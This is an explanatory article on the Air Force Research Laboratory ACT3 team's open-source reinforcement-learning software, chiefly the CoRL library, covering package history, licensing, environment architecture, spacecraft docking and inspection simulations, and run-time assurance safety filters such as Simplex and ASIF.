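# CoRL and the open-source software of the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomy Capability Team 3

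## What has ACT3 released, and in what state is it?

The Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3) is a group within the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which does research for the US Air Force and Space Force. ACT3 aims to move artificial intelligence from research into military use. AFRL describes it as an "AI Special Operations organization" in *About the Autonomy Capability Team (ACT3)*. AFRL's commander commissioned it as an alternative to the ordinary technical directorates, to work like a start-up and draw on researchers from universities and companies as well as from AFRL.

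AFRL puts a computing platform first in its accounts of ACT3. AFRL (2019) called it the Air Force Cognitive Engine (ACE) and described it as open-source software for building AI systems. AFRL has since renamed it the Air and Space Force Cognitive Engine (ASCE) and now describes it as "license free". ACT3 also publishes code on GitHub under the organisation name act3-ace. The identifiable packages there are much narrower than the platform. They are libraries for training the controllers of simulated aircraft and spacecraft, and for stopping those controllers from doing something dangerous.

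### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with simulators

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. For example, the program might control a spacecraft, the deputy, that has to dock with a passive one, the chief. At each time step, the program receives an observation, such as the deputy's position and velocity relative to the chief. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a push from each thruster. The environment, which is the simulated task, then advances by one time step and returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is a number, perhaps positive for getting closer and negative for arriving too fast. The loop repeats until the episode ends in a successful docking, a crash or a timeout.

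Training is meant to raise the expected sum of the rewards in an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ for an episode of n steps. Many algorithms give later rewards somewhat less weight. The training algorithm repeatedly runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely.

Much RL software requires this loop to follow the format of Gym, a library from the company OpenAI. *CoRL* (Merrick, Heiner and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presents ACT3's main library, describes the format. A Gym environment is one class, a self-contained block of code. Its reset method starts an episode and returns the first observation. Its step method takes an action, advances the simulation, and returns the next observation, the reward, a signal for whether the episode is over, and a dictionary of extra information. Two attributes give the type and limits of the actions and observations.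 The format spread because an algorithm that works with one such class can work with any of them.

Gym specifies the interface of the environment class and leaves the implementation to the programmer. Programmers tend to put the physics, observations, reward and rules for ending an episode in the same block of code, written for one particular simulator. The line that reads the deputy's speed calls that simulator's function and assumes its units and coordinate frame. To move the task to a more detailed simulator or a real vehicle, somebody has to find and rewrite every such line. Some of the resulting mistakes raise no error. For example, a policy trained on speeds in metres per second will still run on speeds in feet per second, but it will fly badly.

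This is an obstacle for a laboratory that wants to train with little computation in a crude simulation and then fly the result. ACT3 built CoRL (the Core Reinforcement Learning library) to address it. CoRL keeps the simulator-specific code in replaceable pieces and lets the user assemble the rest from configuration files. It contains no learning algorithms and relies on other libraries for them, in practice RLlib, which is part of Ray, a system for spreading computation over many processors.

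### The packages

AFRL's *Autonomy Capability Team 3* page on GitHub shows a total of 15 repositories (project folders of code and its history), but a stored copy of the page names only five. SafeRL, an older library, is a sixth. An account on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, lists three ACT3 projects, all among these six. The other nine repositories remain unidentified.

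| Package | Purpose | Earliest known release approval | Latest known version | Dependencies and replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRL | Docking and formation-flight tasks with safety filters | AFRL-2021-0064 and 0065 | No numbered release | Gym interface, works best with RLlib; safe-autonomy-sims appears to replace it |
| CoRL | Building RL environments from configuration files | AFRL-2022-2455 (20 May 2022) | 3.16.2 (12 April 2024) | Ray and RLlib |
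| safe-autonomy-dynamics | Equations of motion for aircraft and spacecraft | AFRL-2022-3202 | At least 1.2.3 (in use by April 2024) | safe-autonomy-simulation replaced it inside run-time-assurance |
| run-time-assurance | Safety filters | AFRL-2022-3202 | 1.18.6 (12 September 2025) | safe-autonomy-simulation, JAX |
| safe-autonomy-sims | Docking and inspection tasks for training | AFRL-2023-6156 | No version in its README | CoRL, safe-autonomy-dynamics, run-time-assurance |
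| safe-autonomy-simulation | Framework for continuous-time simulations, with examples | AFRL-2024-3374 | 2.2.1 (9 January 2026) | JAX |

Going by the case numbers, Cunningham, McCarroll and colleagues' *SafeRL* came first. It kept the tasks, the physics and the safety filters in one place. Its two tasks are for a wingman aircraft to rejoin a formation and for a deputy to dock with a chief. According to the README (the front page of a repository), the three-dimensional version of the docking task "does not currently train to successful completion".

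The later packages appear to be SafeRL split into parts. AFRL's *safe-autonomy-dynamics* contains the equations of motion, and ACT3's *run-time-assurance* contains the filters, which check a controller's commands during operation and replace those that would break a safety constraint. Five of SafeRL's six authors worked on both. The tasks went into *safe-autonomy-sims*, and the README on Socket's page for that package describes it as a companion to CoRL and the other two. SafeRL's own README names no successor, but *safe-autonomy-sims* very likely is one, because it has the same docking task and almost the same one-line description. Its README lists only docking and inspection tasks, so SafeRL's aircraft task may not have been carried over.

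In 2024 the team switched physics packages again. According to Safety CLI's *Run-time-assurance* changelog, run-time-assurance moved from safe-autonomy-dynamics to a new package, safe-autonomy-simulation, in version 1.17.0. *safe-autonomy-simulation*, by Cunningham, McCarroll and colleagues, is a framework for running whole simulations in continuous time, and it includes example spacecraft and environments. It comes with JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, but the team still marks JAX support as experimental. The safe-autonomy-sims README on Socket does not reflect the switch, so anyone who follows it with a current version of run-time-assurance would probably install both the old physics package and the new one.

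ACT3 has a separate GitHub organisation, act3-ai, for tools closer to its computing platform. The main one is the *ACE Data Tool*, a command-line program that packs a data set with a description of its contents and history into a "bottle" and moves it to and from online storage. ACT3 labels it prerelease software. The code is public, but ACT3 clearly has its own collaborators in mind. Installing the tool through ACT3's Homebrew collection requires a login to the team's own registry, and ACT3's *Up* scripts, which prepare a new user's computer, also set up a military smart-card reader.

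### Release approvals and the licence

Each of the six packages carries the words "Approved for public release" and at least one case number. Military laboratories review what they publish, including code, for information that should not be made public. The Army's equivalent laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory, describes its procedure in *ARL Open Source Guidance and Instructions*, which refers to a standard form for an operations-security review of all publications, including software, and to further Army rules on releasing software and simulations. The Air Force has its own rules, but the case numbers on ACT3's packages come from a similar process.

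Each approval covers a particular state of the code, and CoRL has had three. AFRL's *CoRL* README on GitHub lists an initial release on 20 May 2022, a second on 2 March 2023 and a third dated "2024-21-03", presumably 21 March 2024. The second case number also appears on the first page of the paper by Merrick and colleagues, so the paper and code seem to have gone through review together. The third approval and version 3.16.2, the latest that ACT3 has put on PyPI, are three weeks apart. In 2023 the safety packages run-time-assurance, safe-autonomy-dynamics and safe-autonomy-sims received consecutive case numbers, which suggests that the team submitted them together.

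This arrangement helps to explain why CoRL's public history is so thin. Snyk's *corl* page lists only six versions on PyPI. Yet the changelog that Safety CLI reproduces runs to 65 pages, and its entries include fixes for pushing code to another repository. The README of version 2.8.0, on PyPI as AFRL's *Core ACT3 Reinforcement Learning (RL) Library*, gives two sets of commands for many jobs, one for GitHub and one for ACT3. So most of the work very likely happened in a private repository, from which the team occasionally exported a copy. A lack of activity on GitHub therefore does not prove that ACT3 has stopped developing CoRL, but outside users do not benefit from private work they cannot access.

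Approval determines who may see the code, but what they may do with it depends on the licence. The notice at the top of CoRL's training script, reproduced in AFRL's *Train rl* documentation, states that the file is a US government work without copyright protection in the United States. It also states that use, dissemination or disclosure is "subject to limitation or restriction", and refers the reader to the README and the LICENSE file. The README includes the words "distribution unlimited". These statements seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled because a distribution mark and a licence do different jobs. They still don't establish whether a company may build CoRL into a product.

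The first half of the notice rests on American law, which denies copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their duties. This may not cover all of the code. The CoRL paper has eight authors, and six of them worked for contractors (Toyon Research Corporation, Jacobs, Heron Systems and STR). Contractors are not federal employees, so any code those six contributed does not automatically fall under the rule. The notice also applies only to the United States, and the code may be protected in other countries.

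Automatic readings of the licence don't help either. The *CoRL* record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the licence as "other", the usual result when a licence text matches none of the standard ones. Ecosyste.ms' *corl* record for the PyPI package lists the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Snyk lists the licence as "Unrecognized". The GNU label is probably a mistake in the package's metadata, because that licence works through copyright and the notice disclaims copyright, at least in the United States. The other two labels are most likely the result of a custom licence text. Anyone may download and read CoRL, but none of these labels establishes that everyone may also use, change and redistribute it, as "open source" in the strict sense requires. Anyone who intends to redistribute CoRL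 should rely only on the LICENSE file.

### Documentation, installation and upkeep

CoRL's README opens with a notice that the repository and its documentation site are "currently under construction". Some form of this notice has remained through at least two releases. An earlier form appeared in the README of version 2.8.0 and was still on AFRL's *CoRL* page at PyPI in December 2026. That form also heads the documentation site, AFRL's *ACT3 RL Core*, where the text mentions only the approval of May 2022.

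The README's points-of-contact section is visibly unfinished. It has separate headings for code contributors and documentation contributors, but each is followed by a raw template command instead of a list of names. The team evidently wrote the page for a documentation generator that replaces such commands with text. GitHub and PyPI do not replace them. The old documentation site gives contact addresses, though one misspells its owner's first name.

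CoRL's installation instructions differ between its documentation site and its READMEs. On the site, AFRL tells users to create an environment with Python 3.10.4, install version 1.2.1 of Poetry (a tool that fetches the other packages a project needs) and run it on the source code. The site's section on installing with pip, Python's standard installer, is empty. The README of version 2.8.0 has the same steps but doesn't specify a version of Poetry. The front page of the current README has commands for building the documentation but none for installing the library. An experienced Python programmer will work out the missing steps, but a newcomer may well give up.

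ACT3's newer wheels, which are packages that pip can install without building anything, support fewer systems than its older ones. The wheel for version 2.8.0 is built for any system with Python 3. The only wheel for 3.16.2 is built for Python 3.10 on Linux, with an ordinary 64-bit PC processor and a fairly recent system library, although Snyk lists that version as compatible with Python 3.11 too. Users with Python 3.11, a Mac or a Windows machine can still try the source archive, but they have to build the package themselves, and its dependencies may not install.

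Those dependencies are also a concern. AFRL states on the documentation site that CoRL can work with any training framework, but that it is limited to RLlib for now. Merrick and colleagues acknowledge "a strong dependency on Ray", because the component that draws the settings of each episode runs as a Ray process. The dependency list at Ecosyste.ms requires exactly version 1.13.0 of Ray and a version below 2 of pydantic, the library that checks CoRL's configuration files. The list's Python range differs from the one Snyk gives for CoRL 3.16.2, so the list probably describes an older release. Even so, anyone adding CoRL to an existing project will probably have to choose package versions that are compatible with CoRL.

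The last release, version 3.16.2, is dated 12 April 2024 on PyPI. Seven months later Snyk rated the project's maintenance as inactive, with the last change to the code five months old. Version 3.16.2 was still the newest on PyPI at the end of 2026.

The safety packages have been better maintained. piwheels, a service that prepares Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, lists 13 releases of *safe-autonomy-simulation* between July 2024 and 9 January 2026, including five in eight days of October 2024. It lists seven releases of *run-time-assurance* from January 2024 to September 2025, with none between October 2024 and September 2025.

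The newest release of *safe-autonomy-simulation* has several things that CoRL lacks. One pip command installs it, and its wheel isn't limited to one operating system or one minor version of Python 3. An automated process on GitHub built and uploaded the files, with a signed record of the exact source code used. CoRL 3.16.2 has no such record, and its upload data suggest that it came from Linux running inside Windows, most likely on a developer's own computer. The newer package also has gaps, such as an empty "Usage" section in its README. But a programmer can install it today without first recreating a 2024 software environment, and its developers were still fixing it this year.

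## How does CoRL build a training environment?

Suppose a team has written its docking task as one Gym class and wants to know whether the deputy learns faster when the observation includes its distance to the chief. The team has to write code to calculate the distance, add it to the observation and change the limits the class declares. Testing another idea, such as a small penalty for using fuel, requires another edit or another layer of code around the class. The team soon has many versions of the task and can't easily see how they differ.

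CoRL lets users make most of these edits in configuration files. Merrick and colleagues divide the environment into small components, and a ready-made environment class assembles those listed in the files. A platform is a simulated object, such as a spacecraft, whose parts are sensors and controllers. Glues connect these parts to an agent by turning sensor readings into observations and actions into controller commands. Rewards and dones are also separate components, and dones determine whether an episode has ended. An agent consists of the glues, rewards and dones that go with a policy. CoRL keeps agents and platforms separate, so one agent can control several spacecraft and two agents can control the same one.

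### One time step

The simpler of the paper's two physical tasks to follow is one-dimensional docking, in which a deputy moves along a line. Its state is its position x and velocity v, and its only control is a thrust T. If its mass is m, then

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = T/m.

Say the deputy has a mass of 10 kilograms and is 100 metres from the docking point, approaching at 1 metre per second, and the policy chooses to brake with a thrust of 1 newton. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The source code in ACT3's *Multi agent env* gives the order of events, though details may have changed since that version:

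1. A glue converts the policy's action into a thrust and gives it to the thrust controller, which stores it on the platform.
2. The simulator reads the stored thrust and advances the physics. The acceleration is 1/10 = 0.1 metres per second squared, so after one second the approach speed is 0.9 metres per second and the distance is 99.05 metres.
3. The sensors measure the new position and velocity, and other glues turn the readings into an observation.
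4. The dones check whether the episode should end.
5. Each reward component calculates a number, and the environment adds up the numbers.
6. The environment checks that the observation is within its declared limits and returns it to the training algorithm with the total reward.

The dones come before the rewards so that a reward can depend on how the episode ended. When a done ends an episode, it labels the result as a win, partial win, draw, partial loss or loss. For example, the time-limit done in ACT3's *Episode length done* records a draw. A reward component can then give a bonus for a win without repeating the test for a successful docking. If the rewards came first, the label would not exist yet when they were calculated, and a finished episode has no next time step in which to give the bonus.

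With several agents, an episode continues by default until every agent is done, but one setting ends it as soon as any agent is done. A shared done evaluates all the agents together and can end the episode for all of them. ACT3's *Concepts* page distinguishes shared dones from dones for the outside world (such as an altitude limit), for one agent's task and for a platform's physical constraints. If a spacecraft is destroyed during a time step, CoRL still calculates its dones and rewards for that step so that the training algorithm receives the penalty for the crash.

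### Configuration files and validators

CoRL's configuration files are mostly in YAML, a plain-text format for lists and settings. Suppose the docking agent already observes its position, and the user wants it to observe its velocity too. If the velocity sensor has the name used here, these entries in the agent's file are enough:

```yaml
parts:
  - part: Sensor_Velocity
glues:
  - functor: corl.glues.common.observe_sensor.ObserveSensor
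    config:
      sensor: Sensor_Velocity
```

The first entry attaches the sensor to the platform. The second adds a standard glue that copies the sensor's reading into the observation. AFRL is right here that a few lines of configuration can replace a new code file, because the code for the sensor and the glue already exists. A calculation that no existing component performs still needs new Python code.

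Every CoRL class has a validator, which checks the class's settings when CoRL creates an object. The validator specifies the type of each setting, tests whether the values make sense together and converts them into the objects the class needs. For example, the validator for a uniform distribution in ACT3's *Parameters* rejects an upper limit below the lower one. The user gets an error message at the start and doesn't have to work out later why training went wrong.

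CoRL checks units in a similar way. If one component supplies a speed in feet per second and another takes metres per second, CoRL converts it. If the second component takes a distance, CoRL reports an error. This prevents unnoticed unit mistakes only if the labels are correct. Merrick and colleagues call their conversion system "very rigid" because users cannot define their own units.

One of the paper's examples contains a mismatch in units. It uses CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. A glue takes the first number in CartPole's state, the cart's position, and gives its unit as "N/A". A reward then uses the result with a tolerance that, according to a comment, is in radians, a unit of angle. The comment is probably left over from a version that used the pole's angle. CoRL can't detect the mismatch because the glue declares no unit. The mistake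 would hardly affect training in this example, which scales the reward down to almost nothing, but it could affect training in a real task.

### How components build on one another

Glues, rewards and dones are all functors, small configurable objects that the environment calls at each time step. They can store state between calls, which is useful for calculating change over time. For example, the reward in ACT3's *Docking distance change reward* keeps a buffer of two values so it can compare the deputy's latest position with the previous one.

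A functor can also wrap another functor and use its output. In the CartPole example, one glue reads the state from the sensor, and a second glue wraps it and subtracts a target value. A reward then takes that difference and returns a higher value when it is small. The user can chain simple functors like this or write a single functor that does the whole calculation. The chain takes more configuration, but the user can reuse its pieces in other tasks.

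The connections form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. If a docking observation, a speed penalty and a done for excessive speed all need the deputy's speed, the glue that calculates the speed has links to all three. Because there are no loops, CoRL can sort the functors so that each one runs after those it depends on. It also finds identical copies of a glue and keeps only one. In this example, it would calculate the speed once per time step instead of three times. Merrick and colleagues say this saves memory and time, but they don't measure how much.

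### Changing the task during training

A policy that always starts 100 metres from the chief may learn to dock only from there. The episode parameter provider (EPP) therefore supplies probability distributions for settings such as the starting position, and the environment draws new values from them for each episode. CoRL includes constant values, uniform distributions, normal distributions with the tails cut off, and random choices from a list.

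The EPP can also change a distribution as training proceeds. Merrick and colleagues suggest a version of CartPole in which the length of the pole varies. At first the EPP might draw lengths only from a narrow range. At the end of each training iteration, the environment gives the EPP the training results, and the EPP can then raise the upper limit. After k increases the length L comes from

L ~ Uniform(a, bₖ), where bₖ = min(b_max, b₀ + k·s).

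Here a is the fixed lower limit, b₀ the first upper limit, s the step size and b_max the final upper limit. If the range starts at 0.5 to 0.6 metres and the step is 0.1 metres, the upper limit reaches 2 metres after 14 increases. The upper limit can't exceed b_max, and CoRL's updater can also lower it towards b₀.

This is a form of curriculum learning, which starts with easy versions of a task and makes them harder. The EPP doesn't have to raise the limit after every iteration. AFRL suggests using the agent's win rate to decide when to make a goal harder, and users can write an EPP with their own rule. The growing pole is only an illustration, since the settings file in the paper's CartPole case study uses an EPP with no parameters.

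Sometimes two components need the same random value. For example, if the size of the docking zone varies between episodes, the done that detects docking and the reward for approaching the zone must use the same size. The user can put the size in CoRL's reference store so that both components receive the same value.

### Connecting a simulator

Someone with an existing Gym environment can start without writing a simulator interface. CoRL treats the whole environment as one platform and passes its observations, rewards and dones through, as in the simplest CartPole example. The docking example is for a simulator that has no Gym interface. It already has code for the deputy's motion, and the user writes three kinds of component around it:

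- **The simulator class** has a reset method and a step method. In ACT3's *Simulator* code, the reset method creates the deputy, wraps it in a platform and takes the first sensor readings. The step method applies the stored thrust, updates the sensors and advances the clock.
- **The platform class** makes the deputy's position and velocity available and stores the latest thrust.
- **The parts** are a position sensor, a velocity sensor and a thrust controller. Each has declared units and limits. ACT3's *Properties* gives these as 50,000 metres in either direction for position, 2,000 metres per second for velocity and 1 newton for thrust.

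The user then registers the parts, and the rest of the task can go into configuration files. A spacecraft that moves along a line needs only a modest amount of code, but a detailed flight simulator with its own clock, coordinate frames and failure modes would need much more.

Each connection can also introduce errors. The platform class in ACT3's *Platform* stores an action only if it is an array with exactly one number. If the class receives anything else, it keeps the previous thrust and raises no error. The rest of CoRL normally supplies the right kind of array, but a programmer who copies the example for a new spacecraft should add an error message for other inputs.

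### Changing the simulator

The agent's file refers to a part by a group name, such as `Sensor_Velocity`, which doesn't specify which simulator's code to use. Programmers register each part under a group name in CoRL's plug-in library, along with any conditions for using it, such as a particular simulator or type of platform. When CoRL builds the environment, it searches the group for the part that best fits the current simulator and platform.

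ACT3's *Plugin library* code scores each candidate by dividing the number of matching conditions by the average of two counts: the conditions in the search and those in the part's registration. If any condition conflicts, the score is zero. A part with no conditions counts as half a match, so it can serve as a fallback. For a search that specifies a simulator and a platform type, the scores are as follows.

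| Conditions on the registered part | Score |
|---|---|
| Same simulator and same platform type | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Same simulator | 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67 |
| None | 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 |
| Different simulator, same platform type | 0 |

With this arrangement, a team can replace a crude simulator with a detailed one, or with an interface to real hardware, without changing the agent's file. The new simulator needs a matching part for every part the agent uses. The units have to be compatible, and the limits should be the same. If somebody forgets to register a part for the new simulator, CoRL may fall back on a general one that isn't suitable.

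Limits matter because glues can use them to scale a reading before the policy receives it. Suppose a glue scales positions between −50,000 and 50,000 metres to numbers between −1 and 1. A reading of 100 metres becomes 0.002. If the new simulator's limits are only 1,000 metres in each direction, the same reading becomes 0.1, which meant 5,000 metres when the policy was trained.

A policy may fly badly in a new simulator even if all the parts match. In the docking example, a deputy of mass m moving at speed v needs a distance of mv²/(2T) to stop at full thrust T. A 10-kilogram deputy moving at 1 metre per second needs 5 metres, so a policy may learn to start braking at 6. If the deputy in the new simulator has a mass of 20 kilograms, it needs 10 metres. Its sensors and thruster have the same units and limits as before, and CoRL reports no error. But the deputy, braking at full thrust, will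 reach the docking point at about 0.6 metres per second. Delays, sensor noise and weak thrusters can cause similar failures.

Two simulators with matching parts give the agent the same interface but not the same motion, although AFRL states that "there is no difference to the agent" between them. CoRL makes it easier to run the policy in the new simulator, check whether it works, and continue training if it doesn't. The EPP can also help by varying the mass during training, if the simulator accepts mass as a setting.

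The paper doesn't test any of this. Merrick and colleagues list "a dramatic reduction in development time" for moving agents to a new simulation among CoRL's contributions, but their two case studies only demonstrate the design, showing the configuration files for CartPole and the code for docking. The researchers don't compare how long the work takes with and without CoRL, and they don't move a trained policy from one simulator to another. The design could plausibly save time, especially for a laboratory with many tasks and several simulators. For a single task in a single simulator, learning CoRL could easily take longer than writing a Gym class.

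### Checking what a policy has learned

CoRL logs each reward component as well as the total. This is useful because a high total can hide bad behaviour. For example, a deputy might collect a small reward for staying near the chief and never dock. The total would rise during training, but the docking bonus would stay at zero in the logs.

After training, CoRL's evaluation framework can test the policy in three stages, each with its own configuration files. The first stage runs episodes from starting conditions that the user chooses, and saves the observations, rewards, dones and platform states to disk. The second calculates measures from the saved episodes, such as the number of successes or the share of the total reward that came from each component. The third puts the results in a table or a web page. Users can later calculate other measures from the saved episodes without running the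 policy again.

### Comparison with other libraries

Several other libraries do part of what CoRL does. Merrick and colleagues compare these libraries' features with CoRL's, but they don't build the same task in two libraries or compare speeds.

| Library | What it has in common with CoRL | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, a continuation of Gym by other developers | Distinguishes a time limit from other endings | One class per environment, with wrappers for changes |
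| PettingZoo | Supports several agents | Agents act in turn, whereas CoRL applies all their actions before advancing the simulator |
| Unity ML-Agents | Separate sensors, policies, rewards and dones | Includes learning algorithms and belongs to a more closed system |
| dm_control, from DeepMind | Builds new tasks from reusable pieces | Files describe the objects and physics, for the MuJoCo physics engine |

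Unity ML-Agents is the most similar to CoRL. The authors prefer CoRL because it can work with any simulator and they consider its glues more flexible than Unity's sensors, though they acknowledge that each new simulator takes some integration work. dm_control almost complements CoRL, because its configuration describes the simulated world, while CoRL's describes what the agent observes and how it earns rewards. The two could in principle work together, and the authors propose a CoRL interface to dm_control as future work.

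CoRL differs from Gym less than the complaint about single large classes suggests, because Gym users can already change observations and rewards with wrappers, which are layers of code around an environment. The CoRL paper accepts that wrappers do a similar job to CoRL's configuration tools. A couple of wrappers may be enough for a small project. CoRL helps more when a task has many variations, since the configuration files record exactly what each variation contains and the validators check them.

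The environment code on CoRL's documentation site also differs from Gymnasium in how it reports the end of an episode. Gymnasium uses separate signals for an episode that reached a real end, such as a docking or a crash, and one that ran out of time. The difference matters for algorithms that estimate future rewards, because a spacecraft could have earned more after a timeout but not after a crash. CoRL's step method returns a single done signal for each agent, so the training algorithm can't tell a timeout from a crash by that signal. Merrick and colleagues say that CoRL's win, draw and loss labels serve the same purpose as Gymnasium's separate signals, but this code doesn't pass those labels outside CoRL.

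### The dependence on Ray

The claim that CoRL can work with any training framework has some basis in its design. A separate experiment class starts the training, so a programmer could write a new one for another library. CoRL also includes policies that don't come from RL, such as one that acts at random and one that follows a script.

The released code is much more closely tied to RLlib. The environment class inherits from RLlib's multi-agent environment class, and the evaluation framework includes an engine only for RLlib. Running the EPP in Ray lets many copies of the environment share the same changing distributions, but the code in ACT3's *Remote* stops with an error if Ray isn't running.

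Someone who wants to use another training library would therefore have to write an experiment class, adapt the environment and policies to that library's format, and add an evaluation engine. They would also need to keep Ray running for the EPP or replace that part of the code. CoRL makes a task much less dependent on a particular simulator, but the released version still ties it to a particular training system.

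## What do the simulations model, and how do the safety filters work?

CoRL relies on other packages for most of the physics and all of the safety filtering. ACT3's flight tasks are simple enough to run thousands of times during training. A user can attach a safety filter to any controller whose commands and equations of motion fit the filter library's format.

### Formation flight, docking and inspection

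In *SafeRL*'s aircraft task, a wingman has to enter and stay inside a region that moves and turns with a lead aircraft. The agent controls throttle and heading in two dimensions, and also flight angle and roll in three. In the docking task, the deputy has to come within a set distance of the chief at a safe relative speed. The deputy has 1-newton thrusters along each axis.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022) presents these SafeRL tasks. Small differences in rewards or actions can make a task much harder, so two laboratories with their own docking tasks can't easily compare algorithms. The paper provides shared tasks with safety constraints, standard evaluation metrics, an interface for safety filters and initial baseline solutions.

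Later work on verifying neural networks describes the two-dimensional docking set-up in more detail. According to *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), the deputy starts 150 metres away and has to come within 0.5 metres. Training uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL method, and the reward has terms for change in distance, thruster use, the safety constraint and final success or failure. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that the policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. SafeRL's README does not explain its warning about training in three-dimensional docking.

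Socket's copy of the safe-autonomy-sims README has no such warning about its own three-dimensional docking task. It also describes inspection, a newer kind of task in which the deputy flies around the chief to view points on a sphere.

| Task | What the agent controls | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Docking | Thrust along three axes | Within the docking distance at a safe speed |
| Translational inspection | Thrust along three axes; the sensor always points at the chief | Every point inspected |
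| Weighted translational inspection | The same | A threshold score |
| Weighted six-degree-of-freedom inspection | Thrust along, and turning force about, three axes | Presumably a threshold score |

Every task except weighted translational inspection also has a version with several deputies. In the weighted tasks, each point has a score that depends on its angle from a chosen direction, so the deputy can concentrate on one side of the chief. The six degrees of freedom are three of position and three of orientation, and the agent itself has to aim the sensor. These details may have changed, because the latest version on PyPI Stats, 4.2.3, uses the newer physics package.

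The deputy can inspect only points that the Sun illuminates. *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) describes a learning-based version with 100 points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10 metres. A point has to be in the sensor's field of view, and its outward direction p and the direction of the Sun s must satisfy

p · s > 0.

This means the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The model then estimates the point's brightness with the Blinn-Phong formula, a standard method in computer graphics, and gives no reward for points whose brightness falls outside an accepted range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (2023) found the formula fast enough for training. The simulated spacecraft is a smooth sphere with no solar panels or antennas to cast shadows on it, so the task is easier than inspecting a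 real satellite.

### The equations of motion

The spacecraft tasks use the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe the deputy's motion relative to the chief:

d²x/dt² = 3n²x + 2n(dy/dt) + Fx/m

d²y/dt² = −2n(dx/dt) + Fy/m

d²z/dt² = −n²z + Fz/m

The chief is at the origin. The x axis points away from the Earth, the y axis points in the chief's direction of motion, and the z axis is perpendicular to both. Fx, Fy and Fz are the thrusts, m is the deputy's mass, and t is time. The mean motion n is the angle the chief travels around the Earth per second, in radians. It equals √(μ/a³), where a is the orbit's radius and μ measures the strength of the Earth's gravity.

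*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses n = 0.001027 radians per second, which gives an orbit of about 102 minutes. If a deputy starts at rest 100 metres above the chief, the term 3n²x accelerates it away at about 0.0003 metres per second squared. A thrust of 1 newton gives a 12-kilogram deputy more than 250 times that acceleration. The orbital terms therefore have little effect over a few seconds, but without thrust the deputy would drift about 1.6 metres in 100 seconds.

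Motion along z doesn't depend on x or y, so the third dimension makes the physics only slightly harder. SafeRL's trouble with three-dimensional docking more likely came from the training settings, the reward or the larger space the agent had to explore.

The equations are a linear approximation which assumes that the chief's orbit is circular and that the two spacecraft are much closer to each other than to the Earth. Dunlap and colleagues limit the separation to 10 kilometres for this reason. They also treat both spacecraft as points and ignore the mass of the fuel the deputy burns. The equations omit air drag and the unevenness of the Earth's gravity. They also don't describe rotation, so the six-degree-of-freedom tasks add separate equations for it.

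### Allowable states and safe states

Run time assurance (RTA) predates its use with neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system on F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it rolled a jet level and pulled it up after the student pilot had passed out. The system works regardless of why the pilot's commands are dangerous. Similarly, an RTA filter can check a neural network's commands without analysing the network.

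The designer first writes each safety rule as a function φ of the system's state s, which includes positions and velocities. The allowable set contains every state that satisfies all the rules now:

C_A = {s : φᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for every i}.

An allowable state can still lead to an unavoidable accident. Suppose a 12-kilogram deputy with a 1-newton thruster is 5 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 1 metre per second. It hasn't hit anything, but it needs mv²/(2T) = 6 metres to stop. The safe set C_S contains only states from which the available thrust can keep the system allowable for all future time.

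An explicit filter has a formula for the safe set, with functions h that are zero or positive inside it. In this example, h = d − mv²/(2T), where d is the distance and v is the approach speed. The filter can evaluate the formula almost instantly, but somebody has to derive it first, which becomes very hard for complicated systems.

An implicit filter instead simulates a backup controller from the state it is checking. The state counts as safe if the simulated path passes only through allowable states and ends in a backup set, where the system can remain safely. For docking, Dunlap and colleagues use a backup set of ellipses around the chief on which the deputy can coast without fuel. An implicit filter needs no formula for the whole safe set, but it must run a simulation every time it checks a command.

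### Simplex and ASIF

A Simplex filter predicts the state one time step ahead. If the predicted state is safe, the filter passes the controller's command unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the backup controller's command.

An active set invariance filter (ASIF) looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller wants. It uses equations of motion of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, where f gives the motion without any command and g gives the effect of the command u. The filter minimises the squared difference ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the desired command, subject to a barrier constraint for each h:

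∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. At the edge of the safe set, h = 0 and the strengthening function α is also zero, so the command can't make h fall further. Inside the set, α is positive and allows h to fall at a limited rate. A steep α lets the controller act freely until the system is close to the edge, while a shallow α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

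Suppose a 12-kilogram craft is moving at 0.9 metres per second with a limit of 1 metre per second, and its policy keeps asking for a forward thrust of 1 newton. These numbers are illustrative and ignore the orbital terms. With h = 1 − v, a thrust T changes h at a rate of −T/12. If α(h) = 0.5h, the barrier constraint is

−T/12 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≥ 0, so T ≤ 12 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6 newtons.

ASIF therefore reduces the thrust to 0.6 newtons. A Simplex filter with a one-second step predicts a speed of 0.983 metres per second and passes the full 1 newton. At the next step it predicts a speed of 1.067 metres per second and switches to the backup. If the backup brakes at 1 newton and both filters hold each command for one second, the craft behaves as follows.

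| Time (seconds) | Speed with Simplex (m/s) | Thrust with Simplex (N) | Speed with ASIF (m/s) | Thrust with ASIF (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.983 | −1 | 0.950 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.15 |
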